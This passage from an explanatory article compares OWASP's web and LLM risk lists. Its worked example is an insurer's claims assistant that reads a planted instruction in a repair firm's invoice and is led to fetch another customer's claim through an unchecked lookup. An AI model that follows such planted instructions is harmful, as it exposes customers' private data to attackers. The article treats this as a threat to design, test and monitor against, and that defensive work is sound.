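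A context window has no such placeholder, because the insurer's instructions and a stranger's invoice reach the model as one stream of tokens. Developers can train a model to favour the insurer's instructions and can mark outside text more clearly. These measures make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a complete fix. The NCSC has not always distinguished them so sharply. The vendor ThreatDown headlined its report on an earlier NCSC warning *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

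David C suggests instead treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more permissions than the person who tricks it into using them. The faulty claims lookup makes the assistant a confused deputy, because its database account can read every claim, while the customer may read only their own. The lookup needs to check who is asking. A parameterised query wouldn't help, because another customer's claim number is a valid value. A missing check of this kind falls under Broken Access Control, the first category on the web list, and the first entry on the API list, Broken Object Level Authorization, describes the flaw almost exactly. An engineer who knows the web list therefore already knows the most important protection against prompt injection for this assistant.

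Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista's rule for such protection, quoted by David C, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule blocks useful work. A repair firm has no right to read any claims, so after reading the firm's invoice, the assistant couldn't look up the claim of the customer who uploaded it. The insurer could avoid this by having a separate model call with no tools read the invoice and pass on only the amount and the date. Ordinary code can check that these are an amount and a date.

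The history of SQL injection justifies the comparison better than its mechanism does. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a developer using a modern framework almost has to make an extra effort to create an SQL injection flaw. The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years* notes that 2021 was the first time since 2007 that Injection wasn't at the top of the web list. By 2025 it had fallen to fifth.

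David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. Safer defaults could help again, but they would have to restrict what a fooled model can do, because no framework can add a placeholder to the context window. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on this kind of design.

### Repair and retesting

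An engineer fixes an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the query. A colleague can confirm the fix by reading the new code, a tester can confirm it by repeating the attack once, and a program can search the remaining code for other queries that paste text into a command. The flaw stays fixed until somebody changes the query.

A prompt injection finding should usually stay open after a fix, because the attack may still work some of the time. Suppose a new filter and a better system prompt reduce an attack's success rate from 4% to 0.5%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should record the new rate beside the finding and has to retest it after every model update.

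It therefore helps to record two findings where a web tester would record one. The first is that the model follows planted instructions, which the insurer can make less frequent but can't eliminate. The second is that the lookup doesn't check the claim number, which the insurer can fix in an afternoon. That fix removes most of the harm that planted instructions can do.

The insurer has to monitor the assistant for the remaining attacks. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the log showed forty refused lookups in one evening, the insurer could suspend the account before the attacker found a route without a check. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model. Websites didn't have to give up databases to avoid SQL injection, because it had a reliable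 fix.

### Three documents side by side

The insurer could use all three OWASP documents for the same assistant, at different points.

| | Web Top 10 (2025) | LLM Top 10 (2026) | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Web applications | Applications that contain a large language model | AI systems of every kind |
| Unit | A group of 5 to 40 CWE flaw types, by cause where possible | A category, which may be a way in, a weakness or a harm | A threat, linked to an asset, a harm and a way in |
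| Evidence | Share of tested applications with each flaw, CVSS scores, and a survey | A practitioner vote and a count of reported incidents | Expert analysis, plus each organisation's own estimates and tests |
| Order | One ranking for everyone, with two places for survey choices | One ranking for everyone, mostly by vote | No fixed ranking, because each organisation makes its own |
| Intended use | Awareness, and a bare minimum for coding and testing | Awareness | Analysing the risks to one system and choosing controls |

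The web list would come first, because an engineer can check the assistant's permissions before anyone has studied the model. The LLM list would add risks that web engineers don't know to look for, and the Exchange's risk analysis would then rank them for this system.

### Ten places

Critics of top-ten lists object that a cutoff at ten distorts attention. The tenth risk gets its own page and a slot in training courses, even though no natural break separates it from the eleventh. At least 341 of the 589 flaw types in the 2025 web data fall outside all ten categories.

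The list can also influence the evidence for its next edition. Before 2021, OWASP asked contributors about roughly 30 flaw types and invited them to add any others they had seen. Contributors rarely did, so the data mostly covered what OWASP already considered important. In 2021, OWASP stopped restricting the flaw types, and the number in the data rose to almost 400. Testers may still look hardest for the flaws they learned about from the list, though.

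Keeping to ten places has also made the categories broader. NVISO counts 12 categories that OWASP has added and only seven that it has removed, the last in 2017. OWASP has made room by merging categories, and half of the current ones cover more than 30 flaw types each. Injection includes cross-site scripting, which OWASP describes as frequent with a low impact, and SQL injection, which it describes as rare with a high impact, so a single rank can't be right for both.

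Short lists have the advantage that people read them. MITRE's dictionary has 968 entries, and a developer with an hour won't learn much from it. OWASP also mentions some risks that didn't make the ten, which *OWASP Top Ten*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University, lists as application resilience, memory corruption and AI-assisted coding. Tanya Janca, one of the web list's lead authors, told longform.social that OWASP had no data showing AI-generated code to be riskier, but added a section on it because of feedback and professional experience.

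This argument supports using the list as a first lesson, but is a poor reason to divide a budget by it. OWASP seems to have had only a few more candidates than places on the LLM list, so leaving risks out matters less there than on the web list. The order matters more, because a company that fixes only the top three risks would neglect the assistant's supply chain and its spending on the basis of a small survey.

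### An awareness list in a contract

Buyers and auditors often treat the web list as a standard that a product can pass, and OWASP acknowledges that organisations have used it that way since 2003. OWASP (2013) listed PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, and the US Federal Trade Commission among those that refer to the list. More recently, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) matches the 2025 categories to compliance controls in 52 pages.

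This causes problems for trainers and testers. Contrast Security, which contributes data to the list, describes trainers who had to teach all ten categories for compliance reasons, even when their programming language had already eliminated some of them. A tester can also satisfy a contract and still miss a lot. NVISO advises against requesting or offering a penetration test "according to the Top 10", because the list omits many flaws and a penetration test can't cover some of the listed categories. Insecure design, for example, starts before anyone has written code, and a tester outside the company can rarely tell whether its staff would respond to an alert.

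OWASP answers that the list is an awareness document and only "the bare minimum" for coding or testing. It recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) to anyone who needs verifiable requirements, as OWASP (2017) already did for organisations that needed a strict standard. It also discourages tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue". But OWASP is less careful in its own project description, where it calls the list "the reference standard" for web risks a few lines before calling it an awareness document.

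The warnings haven't changed buyers' habits much, and some of those habits are defensible. A small company that asks its supplier for a test against the Top 10 will probably get a safer product than one that asks for nothing. But buyers go wrong when they treat a report that shows a pass in every category as proof that the product is secure.

The LLM list is even less suitable as a standard. A supplier can promise that every database query in its code uses parameters, and a reviewer can check this, but no supplier can honestly promise that an assistant will never give a wrong answer or follow a planted instruction. A contract promising a product "free of the OWASP LLM Top 10" would therefore be false when signed. The insurer would do better to name specific requirements from the AISVS, the AI counterpart of the ASVS, and to set a limit for any failure that can only be measured as a rate.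 For instance, the contract could require that no tester obtain another customer's claim in 300 attempts, and that the supplier repeat the test after every model update.
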